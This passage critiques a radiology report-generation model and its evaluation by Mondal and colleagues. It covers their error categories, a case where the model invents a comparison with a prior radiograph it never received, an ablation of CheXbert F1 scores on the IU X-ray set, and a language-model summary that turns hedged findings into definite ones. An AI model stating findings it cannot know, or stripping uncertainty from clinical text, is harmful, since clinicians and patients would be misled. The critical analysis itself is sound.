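Mondal and colleagues sort the errors into missed findings, device errors, findings in the wrong place and false findings, with examples but no counts. These categories describe what is wrong with the report, not which input was missing, so invented comparisons have no category of their own. One of their three sample cases includes such a comparison. The request asked for an evaluation of a PICC line, a long catheter that runs from the arm to a vein near the heart, and the radiologist reported a new one on the right. The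 model received this indication but never mentioned the line. It wrote that, compared with the previous radiograph, "the patient has received a left pectoral pacemaker". The researchers count the omission of the line as an immediate risk and give the model credit for the pacemaker, which was visible but absent from the radiologist's report. They don't mention that the model had no previous radiograph, so it couldn't know the pacemaker was new.

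In an ablation on the IU X-ray archive, CheXbert F1 rose from 0.390 to 0.655 when the model received the patient's history, but another version that combined the history with the image differently scored only 0.382. Most of the gain must therefore depend on how the model merges the two, and perhaps on chance in a test set of 668 cases.

The system can also have a general language model condense its report to the abnormal findings. In one example, the original report described an opacity that might reflect effusion, collapse or aspiration "in the appropriate clinical setting", but the condensed version listed all three as definite. The language model received only the report, without the film or the history that could have justified choosing among them.
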